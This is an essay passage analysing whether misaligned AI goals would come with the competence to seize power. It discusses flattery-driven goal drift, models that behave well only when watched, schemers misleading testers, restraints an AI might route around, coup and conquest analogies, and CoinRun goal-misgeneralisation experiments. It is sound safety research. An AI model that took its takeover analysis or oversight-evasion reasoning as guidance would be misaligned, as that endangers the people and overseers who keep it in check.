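Now suppose that training was meant to make the model nice, but raters gave slightly higher scores when it flattered them. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem nice and also to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice this second desire, but no failed simulation shows that the desire is a mistake, and making people dependent gets the model something it wants. It might decide to drop the flattery, but it might equally decide to drop the niceness or merge the two into some new trait, and it would judge these options by the values it has at that moment.

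A skeptic can answer that a model could want its values to match its trainers' intentions, and would then treat any mismatch as an error to fix. That would work, but trainers would first have to instil this desire and make it strong enough to override the model's other desires, so they would face the original problem again with a different goal.

A model can repair a flaw in its skill only if the flaw is small enough for the model to notice that something is wrong, and only if it can undo the error. The logarithm example therefore best supports the defenders on the technical parts of a takeover.

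### What training can tell apart

The asymmetry has a simple mathematical core. Suppose two models plan equally well but have different goals, A and B. Let *f*(*x*) be how often situation *x* comes up in training, and let *L* be the loss, the penalty that training gives an act. Write *a*(*x*) for what the model with goal A does in situation *x* and *b*(*x*) for what the model with goal B does. The difference between their average losses is

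Σ *f*(*x*) × [*L*(*x*, *a*(*x*)) − *L*(*x*, *b*(*x*))],

where Σ means adding up over all situations. Wherever the two goals lead to the same act, the bracket is zero. The scores therefore favour one goal over the other only through situations where the goals lead to different acts, and they favour the right one only if the grader scores those acts correctly. A situation that never comes up has *f*(*x*) = 0 and adds nothing, however different the two acts would be.

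In an invented example, a company trains a bookkeeping assistant over 10,000 episodes. Goal A is to keep the client's books accurate, and goal B is to keep the client pleased. Clients nearly always like accurate books, so the goals conflict in only 20 episodes, in which the client has made an error and would rather not hear about it. The grader prefers the soothing reply in 15 of those. The assistant also has a habit of starting tasks before reading all the files. This planning flaw spoils 2% of its tasks, and the grader notices every time.

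| | Planning flaw | Choice of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes where it makes a difference | 200 | 20 |
| Grader pushes the right way | 200 | 5 |
| Grader pushes the wrong way | 0 | 15 |
| Net push | **200 towards better planning** | **10 towards the wrong goal** |

Training has 200 opportunities to correct the flaw, but on balance it pushes the assistant towards the wrong goal. This count is crude because it weights every episode equally and ignores that the corrections stop once the flaw is gone. In general, if the goals disagree in *m* episodes and the grader favours the intended goal in a fraction *p* of them, the net push towards the intended goal is *m*(2*p* − 1). In the example, this is 20 × (0.5 − 1) = −10.

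By the same formula, more data helps only if the grader is right more often than wrong. If the company collects 1,000 episodes in which the goals disagree and keeps the same grader, the net push towards the wrong goal grows to 500. If it first finds a grader who is right three times in four, the same 1,000 episodes give a net push of 500 towards the intended goal, which is larger than the push on planning. So goals get weaker feedback only when disagreements are rare or graders are bad at judging them.

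Gradient descent favours some solutions over others that score equally well, so even a loss difference of zero does not make two goals equally likely. Critics of the takeover argument are right to object when someone merely counts the goals that would fit the data. If "keep accurate books" is simpler for a network to represent than "keep accurate books unless nobody will check", gradient descent may favour honesty. It is harder to say which of two similar goals it would favour. Sam Marks, another commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post, compares valuing human happiness with valuing presses of the thumbs-up button that reports it. He thinks both would seem about equally simple to an AI that knows enough about the world. He also writes that "good priors won't save us" if the reward itself systematically favours looking good over being good.

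### The same sum applies to takeover skills

The derivation applies to skills as well as goals. If two models have the same goal but only one is capable of running a conspiracy, and no training task calls for anything of the kind, both do the same things and receive the same scores. The loss difference is zero, as it was for two goals that differ only at a power opportunity. Skills specific to takeover therefore get no training signal, so the asymmetry reply applies to general planning but not to those skills.

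Belrose makes a similar point in the discussion with Byrnes. Some people worry about AI systems that keep learning after deployment, because such learning is less stable. She replies that the instability "hurts capabilities as well as alignment", so anyone who expects it to hurt alignment more needs a specific argument. This is the burden version of the symmetry objection applied to one case, and saying "nobody trained it for this" does not meet that burden.

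Defenders can still ask what a model is likely to do in situations its training didn't cover. A model that reasons well elsewhere could fail at conspiracies without any special fault in its reasoning. It may simply lack knowledge, as a brilliant newcomer to a city doesn't know whom to trust. A model could also naturally learn to behave well only when somebody may be checking, because raters can reward only the behaviour they see. Training can therefore leave gaps in both skills and goals. A model that reasons well can sometimes fill gaps in its knowledge by asking, reading and trying things out, but if it has the wrong goal, it has no reason to fill the gap in its restraint.

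How quickly reasoning can fill the gap depends on the skill. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, points out that some subjects have an external check that is always right. A chess program detects checkmate, and proof-checking software confirms that a formal proof is valid, so a model can practise these skills without limit. Byrnes says military strategy, law and running a business have no equivalent. These skills are much closer to what a takeover requires, and feedback on them is slow and open to dispute, as it is for goals.

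Byrnes answers this difficulty with what he calls discernment, the ability to tell whether an idea is coherent before anybody tests it. Human mathematicians built modern mathematics without proof-checking software, and they got better at spotting promising ideas along the way. Byrnes considers discernment the engine of progress in any field, with experiments as the fuel. He imagines a cynic replying that the fields without an outside judge are the ones that have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He finds some truth in this but thinks it is much too strong.

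If AI systems acquire discernment that works in every field, fewer skills will be specific to takeover, because a system could reject most bad plans by thinking about them. In January 2025 Byrnes did not think publicly available models could select good ideas and build on them without limit. He expected a later advance to change this but declined to say how soon. Until then, the asymmetry reply remains weak for the parts of a takeover that depend on how other people react.

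### Preference data pushes back too

The other main challenge to the asymmetry concerns goals. Developers train models on large collections of human preferences, and a model loses points for lying or threatening people just as it does for miscalculating. Companies put great effort into such data even for harms far short of a takeover, and as models improve, they can help write and check the data. Optimists conclude that people may correct a model's conduct as strongly as reality corrects its beliefs.

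This is right about conduct that raters can see and judge. An openly malicious model would behave differently from a decent one in thousands of episodes, and raters would nearly always prefer the decent one, so both *m* and *p* in the formula would be high. The problem is goals that lead to the same behaviour as the intended one in almost every episode.

Flattery comes up often, so *m* is fairly high, but raters often reward it, so *p* is low. Almost everybody would say they do not want an AI to kill them or seize control of their country, even though people's preferences are unclear in borderline cases. Raters would therefore get takeover cases right nearly every time, so *p* is close to 1, but *m* is zero because the real case never comes up.

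One remedy is to raise *m*. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on decisions such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if they get the chance. Raters could easily judge these decisions. But it also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A model may also learn to give the right answer to a question about world government without learning to act on it, which is easier to learn and gets the same score.

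A more general worry is that developers correct faulty feedback by looking at the results and fixing what seems wrong. Their own impression of the results then becomes the feedback that matters, and it has blind spots too. Two proposals try to help people judge better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate other AIs. Both give people more information, but both still need a final judge who can't be fooled.

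Optimists have a good reply to part of this. Feedback shapes an AI's habits, and the AI need not end up wanting the feedback itself, so feedback can be useful even if it would be unsafe for an AI to maximise. Suppose a model says it hates dogs and then denies having said so. If its trainers catch the lie and penalise it, similar lies become less likely. The model may have learned to be honest where a human would lie, or it may have learned something strange that also fits the feedback. Imperfect feedback can therefore produce a good goal, but nobody can tell from the feedback alone whether it has.

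### A goal may need only a pointer

Skills require a great deal of knowledge, but learning a goal might only require directing the model to knowledge it already has. By the time developers train a language model to be helpful, it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing about kindness, promises and harm. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, whereas adapting it to write good summaries cost thousands. A model needs billions of words to learn language, but only some thousands of human judgements to learn which task people want it to do. If alignment takes this little money and data, it can keep up with each increase in ability.

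A pointer would also carry over to new situations better than a long list of rules. A model that uses its own concept of harm can apply it to a weapon nobody has invented yet. As the model learns more about the world, it also understands better what would be harmful, so the learning that makes it more skilled benefits its goal too.

All this depends on which concept the pointer ends up on. A model that understands harm also understands what raters will regard as harm, and what they will fail to notice. These concepts are closely related and lead to the same act nearly every time, so a few thousand judgements may be enough to move the pointer close to the right concept but not enough to single it out. Needing so few examples is not wholly reassuring, because if a few thousand can move the pointer to the right place, a few thousand bad ones can presumably move it away again.

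Training might also create no pointer at all. A model might learn many separate habits, such as refusing to help with bombs and apologising for mistakes, without linking any of them to a general concept of what people value. Each habit would work in the cases that produced it. The model could still explain the general concept well, because it learned the concept from reading and the habits from reward. A language model's excellent grasp of ethics therefore shows that it has a concept for a pointer to point at, but not whether its decisions use that concept.

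### Judging and achieving

Some optimists go further and argue the reverse, that alignment carries over better than skill because judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. Byrnes attributes this view to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. Preferences can cover acts that nobody yet knows how to perform. Byrnes, for example, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one.

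A good deal of evidence suggests that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Small children know what they want, and whether they have got it, long before they can get it for themselves. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have often been made by adding a small component to a much larger network. A judge that is unsure about an unfamiliar plan can also assume the worst and reject it, whereas an agent that rejects everything unfamiliar gets nothing done. This last argument is the most relevant to takeover, since a cautious model could turn down an opportunity to gain power because it was unfamiliar.

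*GRAM* (2025) compared two kinds of reward model, or judge. One turns an answer directly into a score, and the other generates its verdict as text. The direct scorers did better on 1,000 familiar test cases, and the generators did better on 3,000 unfamiliar ones. So the judges that generalised less well were the simple scorers, whose small size had seemed to show that judging is easy. It is also not settled whether judges generalise better than the models they train. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) observes that some explanations for the success of a common training method assume this without saying so. It also notes that one comparison bearing on the assumption changes two features of the reward model at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of either.

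An AI judge that evaluates answers well can also give poor feedback for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used AI judges to train other models and rated the results on a scale like the one for chess players. When the judges reasoned before answering, the model trained with a specially trained judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 with further training. At the same point, the model trained with an ordinary judge scored 542. When the judges gave only an answer, the model trained with the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476. A separate experiment in the paper found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test need not be the best one to train with.

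*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows how such a decline can happen. To train a model to imitate experts, the researchers built a scorer to tell the experts' responses from the model's, froze it, and trained the model to score well. The model learned to exploit the length of its responses. By the end of training, the frozen scorer ranked the experts' responses above the model's only about 8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The remedy was to keep updating the scorer as the model changed, which works only where developers can look at the model's latest behaviour and try again.

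The judge in these experiments is outside the model. With a model's goal, it also matters whether the model acts on its own judgement. A model could correctly predict that people would condemn a seizure of power, explain why, and carry it out anyway. Byrnes thinks this is where optimists and pessimists disagree. Optimists argue that if an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or harmless, its understanding of people's wishes can guide it through a wide range of new situations. Pessimists question whether it is robustly motivated in the first place. Easy judging makes it much more plausible that this understanding could guide a motivated AI, but does little to show that the AI would be motivated.

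Byrnes adds that the answer depends on how closely people supervise the AI. When people take part at every stage, they can judge each new option as it appears, and the AI has to extend its goal only slightly without their help. An AI that works alone for a long time keeps creating new options and new ways of thinking about them. He doubts that today's close supervision will last, because people will eventually build systems that make progress without it.

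### How well models already carry over

Carlsmith finds some comfort in experience with existing models. In November 2025, he wrote that fairly basic training had produced good conduct that carried over reasonably well to situations outside training. He also complained that people who worry about AI often treat each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more incidents as evidence that it is easy.

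Carlsmith compares a model's restraint to an image classifier's ability to recognise cats. Researchers can construct pictures that fool the classifier but would never fool a person, so it evidently does not recognise cats the way people do. It can still label ordinary new photographs reliably. Carlsmith thinks a model with strange motives might similarly be reliable at telling acceptable acts from unacceptable ones in the situations it actually meets.

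If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent situations, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.03%. But this holds only for situations of the kind sampled. Good behaviour on a million unfamiliar customer complaints would be strong evidence about the next complaint, but very weak evidence about what the model would do with an unguarded route to the company's servers. Carlsmith is very worried that a scheming model might behave well in order to mislead its testers about what it will do later, and he acknowledges that a classifier has no such motive when it labels cats correctly.

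Carlsmith's argument is stronger against the idea that moving to dangerous situations must be a huge change for the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might increase a model's abilities only where it has no chance to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it important work. Its first real opportunity to seize power would still be new in some way, but the difference might be small. A small change would help both the goal and the skills carry over, so, as with the first branch of the skeptics' dilemma, it is reassuring only if the goal was right to begin with.

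### Must a failed goal seek power?

Even if a goal fails to carry over, the model may have no wish to take control. It might become rude, refuse to work, or develop an obsession with prime numbers. The earlier formula for dangerous failure counted every failed goal as dangerous if competence held. A fuller version multiplies by *r*, the share of goal failures in which the model wants power enough to try for it:

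chance of a dangerous attempt that the model can carry through = *g* × *r* × (1 − *q*),

where *q* is now the chance that competence fails in those particular cases. With the illustrative values used before, *g* = 30% and *q* = 30%, the danger is 21% if every failed goal seeks power and 2.1% if one in ten does. This reduction has nothing to do with the symmetry objection. A skeptic could accept that skills carry over perfectly and still expect little danger because *r* is small.

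Carlsmith treats the decision to go rogue as a balance of motives. The model's ambition, meaning how much it wants what power would bring, counts in favour. Its aversion to the methods involved, its fear of the consequences of failure, and its satisfaction with what it can get by behaving count against. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so that any ambition at all would be enough to motivate one. That assumption may be fair for a vastly superior system, but it is much less fair for the intermediate systems Carlsmith has in mind, whose takeover attempts could easily fail.

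Ambition in this sense usually requires a goal about the long-term future, because power takes time to acquire and use. A model might develop such a goal by accident, as one of many strange desires. Carlsmith is more concerned that developers will give models such a goal on purpose, since customers will want AI systems that can pursue a result for years. He notes that wanting such a result is still different from wanting to shape the entire future, and that many useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, need no long-term goal.

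Carlsmith places most of his hope in motives that apply to acts instead of outcomes. Someone who is honest in this sense won't tell a lie today even to prevent five tomorrow, because they aren't trying to minimise the total number of lies in the world. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned a slightly wrong version of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", that matches honesty throughout training but departs from it in some unusual cases. The AI may say odd things in those cases, but that doesn't amount to planning a takeover. A slightly wrong goal about the future is more dangerous, because an AI that pushes hard towards nearly any long-term outcome has a use for power.

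But a useful AI will probably have both kinds of motive. It will pursue long-term results for its users while its restraints forbid certain ways of getting them, and the harder it pursues the results, the more it gains from finding a way around the restraints. If it will not lie, it may find a route to power that involves no lies. Restraints are fragile for the same reason long plans are, because many things all have to go right. Here, the restraints have to cover every route. If there are 20 routes and each has an independent 95% chance of being covered, the chance that all are covered is only 36%. With three routes it is 86%, which is why Carlsmith wants developers to limit a model's options as well as its motives. A single general restraint, such as an aversion to going against its overseers' wishes, would do better than these figures because it could cover many routes at once.

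Restraints also need the right strength. A large enough prize will outweigh weak restraints, while absolute ones may make the model too timid to be useful. Carlsmith expects developers will have to settle for something in between. He knows of no good argument that a slight error in such restraints would probably lead to catastrophe rather than some other odd result, and he would like to see one. But he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

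The size of *r* depends heavily on which part of the goal fails. If a model's whole set of motives drifts at random, most of the results will probably be useless or merely strange. But if only its restraint lapses and its long-term task stays in place, power is immediately useful for that task, and less prevents the model from seeking it. The server agent that respects its permissions only under review is an example of this second kind of failure, because it would keep its task and the skills to do it.

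## What human evolution and human seizures of power show

Soares's main example is human beings, the only known general intelligence to have taken on problems far from those that shaped it. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors and their relatives leave descendants, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. It never favoured rocket engineering, yet people reached the Moon, and Soares points out that this did not require killing off the worst rocket engineers for many generations. People's skill at solving problems carried over to the modern world, but their devotion to reproduction did not, as the invention of condoms shows.

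At face value, this refutes the strong version of the symmetry objection, because competence persisted in a world where the goal failed. A single case can't show how often that happens, so it doesn't refute the moderate version.

It is less clear that anything in people failed. In Soares's account, early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, with no idea of genetic fitness. People today do both for the same reasons. Their drives carried over to the modern world about as well as their skills did, but satisfying those drives no longer leads so reliably to children. The modern world exposed a mismatch between drives and genetic fitness that already existed. This matters for the symmetry objection because a goal that was wrong from the start can lead to trouble in a new setting even if the change damages nothing, including competence.

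Some writers deny that the goal failed. As Byrnes summarises their case, although most countries have well below the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population steady, humanity has not gone extinct, most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle the universe. But Byrnes notes that people do not want genetic fitness as such. If they did, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors.

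The Moon landing is also weaker evidence about first attempts than it looks. People had roughly modern brains 100,000 years ago but built no rockets for nearly all of the time since. When they did, they relied on centuries of recorded physics and many failures. The first six spacecraft in America's Ranger programme, which was meant to photograph the Moon up close, all failed. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed the mission down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. The final descent worked the first time, but almost everything leading up to it had been practised. Skeptics can fairly add that a crashed probe did not make the next Moon mission harder, whereas a failed attempt to seize power could alert people to the next one.

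### Pope's rebuttal

Quintin Pope replied to Soares in 2023 that the human case is no evidence about AI. He argued that other animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die. Only their genes pass to the next generation, and evolution changes those very slowly. Human culture allowed some of what one generation learned to reach the next.

By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Human ability could therefore rise sharply without any sudden improvement in the brain, once people had found a way to pass on their knowledge before they died.

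Pope argues that AI developers have no similar waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of short-lived learners and deleting each one, so he doesn't think a simple change could make much more learning possible.

He also rejects the comparison between ancient and modern goals. Each person starts with a fresh brain and learns in the world they are born into, so nobody was trained in prehistoric Africa and then released into a modern city. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two models trained on different data than one model facing a new situation, and modern contraception is not evidence of how a trained model's goal will hold up.

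If Pope is right, defenders lose their best-known example of skill carrying over when a goal does not, and they need other evidence to meet the burden version of the objection. Pope also gives skeptics some direct support, because he expects an AI to struggle to become competent in a new field without gathering data from it, much as scientific theory can only go so far without experiments.

Pope is optimistic mainly because he expects goals to hold, and he is not defending the symmetry objection. His account of culture also raises a problem for skeptics, because if shared knowledge is what made people capable, a language model starts with a great deal of it, including histories of how others gained power and why they lost it. These histories leave out much of what the participants did, as Reed's argument about practice would suggest, but they are more than a complete novice would have.

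### The designer who went away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. He instead imagines Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests groups of them in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. Some people dislike the appetite she gave them so much that they take Ozempic to suppress it.

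Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, and human learning within a lifetime stands for its training. Her absence stands for a period when the AI works things out and acts without detailed human approval. The story avoids much of Pope's criticism because Ev deliberately designs the drives and the learning process, as programmers would. Modern people surprise Ev, and Byrnes's point is that an AI might surprise its programmers in the same way. He leaves open whether she should be pleased with modern people, since she is fictional and could have had any of several aims.

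Ev is surprised by the results of autonomous learning, in which people keep improving without anyone supplying new training data. Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians who are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. Such learners produce ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build on them.

This gives defenders a better reply to the symmetry objection than the original comparison did, because people created most of their new situations themselves. Each generation went a little beyond what it had already mastered, so people became more competent as their world grew less like the one they evolved in, while their evolved drives stayed the same. An AI that learned this way could likewise be competent in situations its designers never imagined, because it would have reached them step by step.

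The reply works only for an AI that keeps learning like this, and Byrnes thought the public models of January 2025 barely did. It also doesn't help much with an opportunity that arises by chance, such as the lapse in review in the earlier server example. The AI did not build up to that lapse, so its skill at exploiting it has to come from elsewhere.

Ev's story also depends on her long absence. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) describes this absence as "slack", meaning how much a learner can do before anyone corrects it. A model that gets human feedback on every answer has little slack, while one that chooses its own training data could have a lot. More slack gives an AI more time to practise unsupervised and its goal more time to drift, so close supervision should limit both. But measuring slack would not settle the wider argument because, as a reply to the post points out, Soares's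 side would not concede if there were little of it, though Pope's side would concede if there were a lot.

### Three conquests by small forces

Rocketry depends on physics, but a takeover depends mostly on how people react. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked at three European commanders of the early 1500s who won power in places they barely knew.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
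|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire, 1519–1521 | Inca empire, from 1532 | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 |
| European troops | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local support | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege | Some of the Inca generals | Local allies in many of his fights |
| Disease and civil war | Smallpox partway through | Plague and civil war | Neither played a part |

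Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and absorbed the survivors into his army. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him. Afonso faced enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with few resources, little local knowledge and only a modest lead in technology. He thinks an AI might do the same without miraculous weapons.

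Kokotajlo's explanation of the European conquerors' success, however, gives skeptics considerable support. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He suggests they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that he thinks the Europeans had gained from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Kokotajlo accepts that presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and says that greater intelligence might "perhaps" make up for it. The symmetry objection disputes exactly this, and the conquests cannot settle the dispute if the winners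 were the side with experience.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall questions the picture of a few Europeans defeating an empire. He shows that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk and follow-up discussion, Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. He describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next fight.

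This makes the conquests less impressive as feats of a small group, but it also suggests a way round the symmetry objection. A newcomer may not need every skill if it can recruit people who have the ones it lacks. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating everyone else, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. But the newcomer has to win and keep those allies. Cortés found many peoples who already resented Aztec rule, and an AI might not find similar discontent.

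Another common objection is that disease explains the conquests. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled their capital, that it struck Cortés's allies as well, and that it played no part in Afonso's campaign. He notes that he is not a historian. His reply makes it unlikely that disease explains all three conquests, but disease may still have mattered a great deal in two of them.

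Restall's work also complicates the claim about experience. He describes the conquistadors as freebooting tradesmen, not royal soldiers, according to ICT, a news outlet covering Native American affairs. The study guide publisher SuperSummary notes that most had little experience as professional soldiers. This helps defenders a little, but the expeditions' commanders could still draw on decades of Spanish conquest.

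The conquerors also survived serious mistakes. Cortés lost much of his force escaping from the Aztec capital in 1520 and returned the next year with a far larger one. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors were nearly wiped out several times. An AI whose first attempt failed might not have time to rebuild, particularly if its overseers could delete it.

The three cases are a biased sample too, because people remember conquests better than failed expeditions. Kokotajlo had not heard of Afonso before he began the essay. He predicted from the first two cases that he would find a third, and found it after about twenty minutes of searching. That is some evidence that such successes were common, but a search for conquerors will turn up few failures. When asked about failures at his talk, he recalled perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Most of them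 never met an empire, so they are better evidence about luck than about skill at seizing power.

### How often coups succeed

Coups offer a much larger sample that includes failures. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by military officers or other state insiders to remove a country's leader. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In October 2024, their dataset listed 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9%) had succeeded. The version they posted on 29 August 2026 adds an attempt in Niger that day, and they warn of substantial revisions to come. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* also gives a success rate of about half for the 1970s, when plotters made around a dozen attempts a year.

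About half of coup attempts succeed, even though few plotters can have had much practice at leading one, so people can seize power without rehearsing it. The strong version of the symmetry objection requires competence to fail whenever the goal does. If coup plotters were a fair guide to AI, competence would fail only about half the time.

Coup leaders are not a fair guide to how well an AI without practice would seize power, because they start with most of the skills they need. By definition they come from inside the state. A colonel may be new to coups but has spent decades commanding troops, and knows which officers matter and where their loyalties lie. The closest AI equivalent would be a system that already helps to run a government or an army, not one fresh from training.

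Position seems to matter as well as skill. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup's chance of success rises with the rank of its leaders. According to the review in War on the Rocks, senior generals can use their connections to control information and convince everyone that the coup has already won. That belief can make the coup succeed. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, soldiers on the spot cannot easily tell which side is winning, and choosing the wrong one is extremely dangerous for them.

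In Benin in December 2025, coup plotters did the technical parts well and still lost. Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, by a scholar who maintains another coup dataset, reports that the country had not had a genuine attempt since January 1975. About a dozen plotters nevertheless captured the national television station and broadcast from it, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and a regional alliance deployed troops. The scholar thinks this convinced anyone still undecided that the government would win. This fits the skeptics' expectation that a takeover will fail at the steps that depend on other people's reactions. However, neighbouring countries did not respond this way to most coups in that part of Africa since 2020, so the outcome in Benin depended partly on who chose to intervene.

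The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. When they checked earlier datasets, they found 167 supposed coup attempts with no open challenge to the leader, most of them plots or rumours. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Leaving out the conspiracies gives a success rate of 54%, and counting them as failures lowers it to 41%. Including plots that nobody discovered, or that the plotters quietly gave up, would lower it further.

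For an AI that can wait, the higher figure may be more relevant. Human plotters tend to act when they like their chances, and a patient AI would do the same. It could then be likely to succeed when it acted, even if it would have failed on most other days. This helps defenders only if the AI can judge its chances well.

Holding power for seven days is also much easier than keeping the lasting control at issue in an AI takeover. A coup usually replaces a state's leaders while the rest of the state keeps running. Officials and soldiers can go back to work under the new leader, and many have good reason to. They might resist far harder if the new leader were an AI.

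Human plotters also know people in ways that an AI may not. They have spent their lives reading faces, trading favours and working out whom to trust, so a coup is more familiar to them than its rarity suggests. An AI would have other advantages, such as being able to run many copies of itself at once, but it would have no rank or old comrades. A government could give it something like rank, even if it had never practised a coup, by putting it in charge of communications or supplies for ordinary reasons.

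## Experiments that separate what a model can do from what it pursues

Coups and conquests are hard to interpret because no experimenter chose the skills and motives of the people involved. Researchers can choose what an AI system is trained on, change one feature of its situation afterwards, and observe whether it loses its skill, stops pursuing the intended goal, or both. The earliest experiments of this kind used simple video games.

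### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its own actions, and gave a reward only for collecting the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the networks still got past the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

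This result belongs in the dangerous cell of the two-by-two table, where the model stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, although missing a coin is harmless. The loss-difference sum explains why training allowed this. As long as the coin was at the end of the level, running right and seeking the coin produced the same moves and the same score.

The team found the same pattern in three other games.

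| Game | Training | Changed test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with two objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

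The gem is a borderline case. Training never settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent failed only if its trainers meant shape.

Since "still competent" can be a matter of opinion, Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. Take the path τ that an agent follows across a small grid. The probability of that path, if the agent is aiming at something, is

*p*(τ | aiming) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*),

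where *R* runs over the squares it might be aiming for and η(*R*) is the weight given to each square in advance. A similar sum over fixed rules for moving, which aim at nothing, gives the probability of the path if the agent has no target. If the first number is larger, the agent counts as pursuing something. On this test, a path to the square where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, the same as a path to the real goal. A path that got stuck after the researchers moved the starting point had a probability of about 0.07. The sums quickly become too large to compute outside toy worlds, so nobody can apply the test directly to a modern language model.

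Even in CoinRun, the agent's goal differed between two parts of its network. One part chose moves, and the other estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimator gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place its estimator rated highest. Skeptics could reasonably expect such internal inconsistencies to make a larger system pursue its goals less effectively, though this agent kept running right without difficulty.

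The CoinRun results also don't give *q*, the share of goal failures in which competence failed too, which we need to assess the symmetry objection. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and dead ends on levels like those in training, but counted missed coins on the changed levels. An agent that misses the coin and still reaches the end has navigated well, so competence often survived.

### Variety in training

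Langosco and colleagues largely corrected the agent's goal by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at the AI company DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Developers therefore can't assume that a little variety in training will always be enough.

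The same principle explains why the agents' skill survived. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agents had practised dodging obstacles in many layouts but had seen the coin in only one position. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for this kind of failure, because agents trained in too few settings tend to memorise moves and then fail at everything when the setting changes. The CoinRun agents carried over what training had varied but not what it had held fixed. This supports the defenders' claim that broad feedback makes skill robust, but also the skeptics' claim that it doesn't protect skills specific to takeover, which training never exercises.

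A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent generalised to the right goal when it kept learning in the changed levels, even without information about reward there. This is encouraging for developers who can let a system spend time in the new situation before its conduct matters, but a real opportunity to seize power does not allow that.

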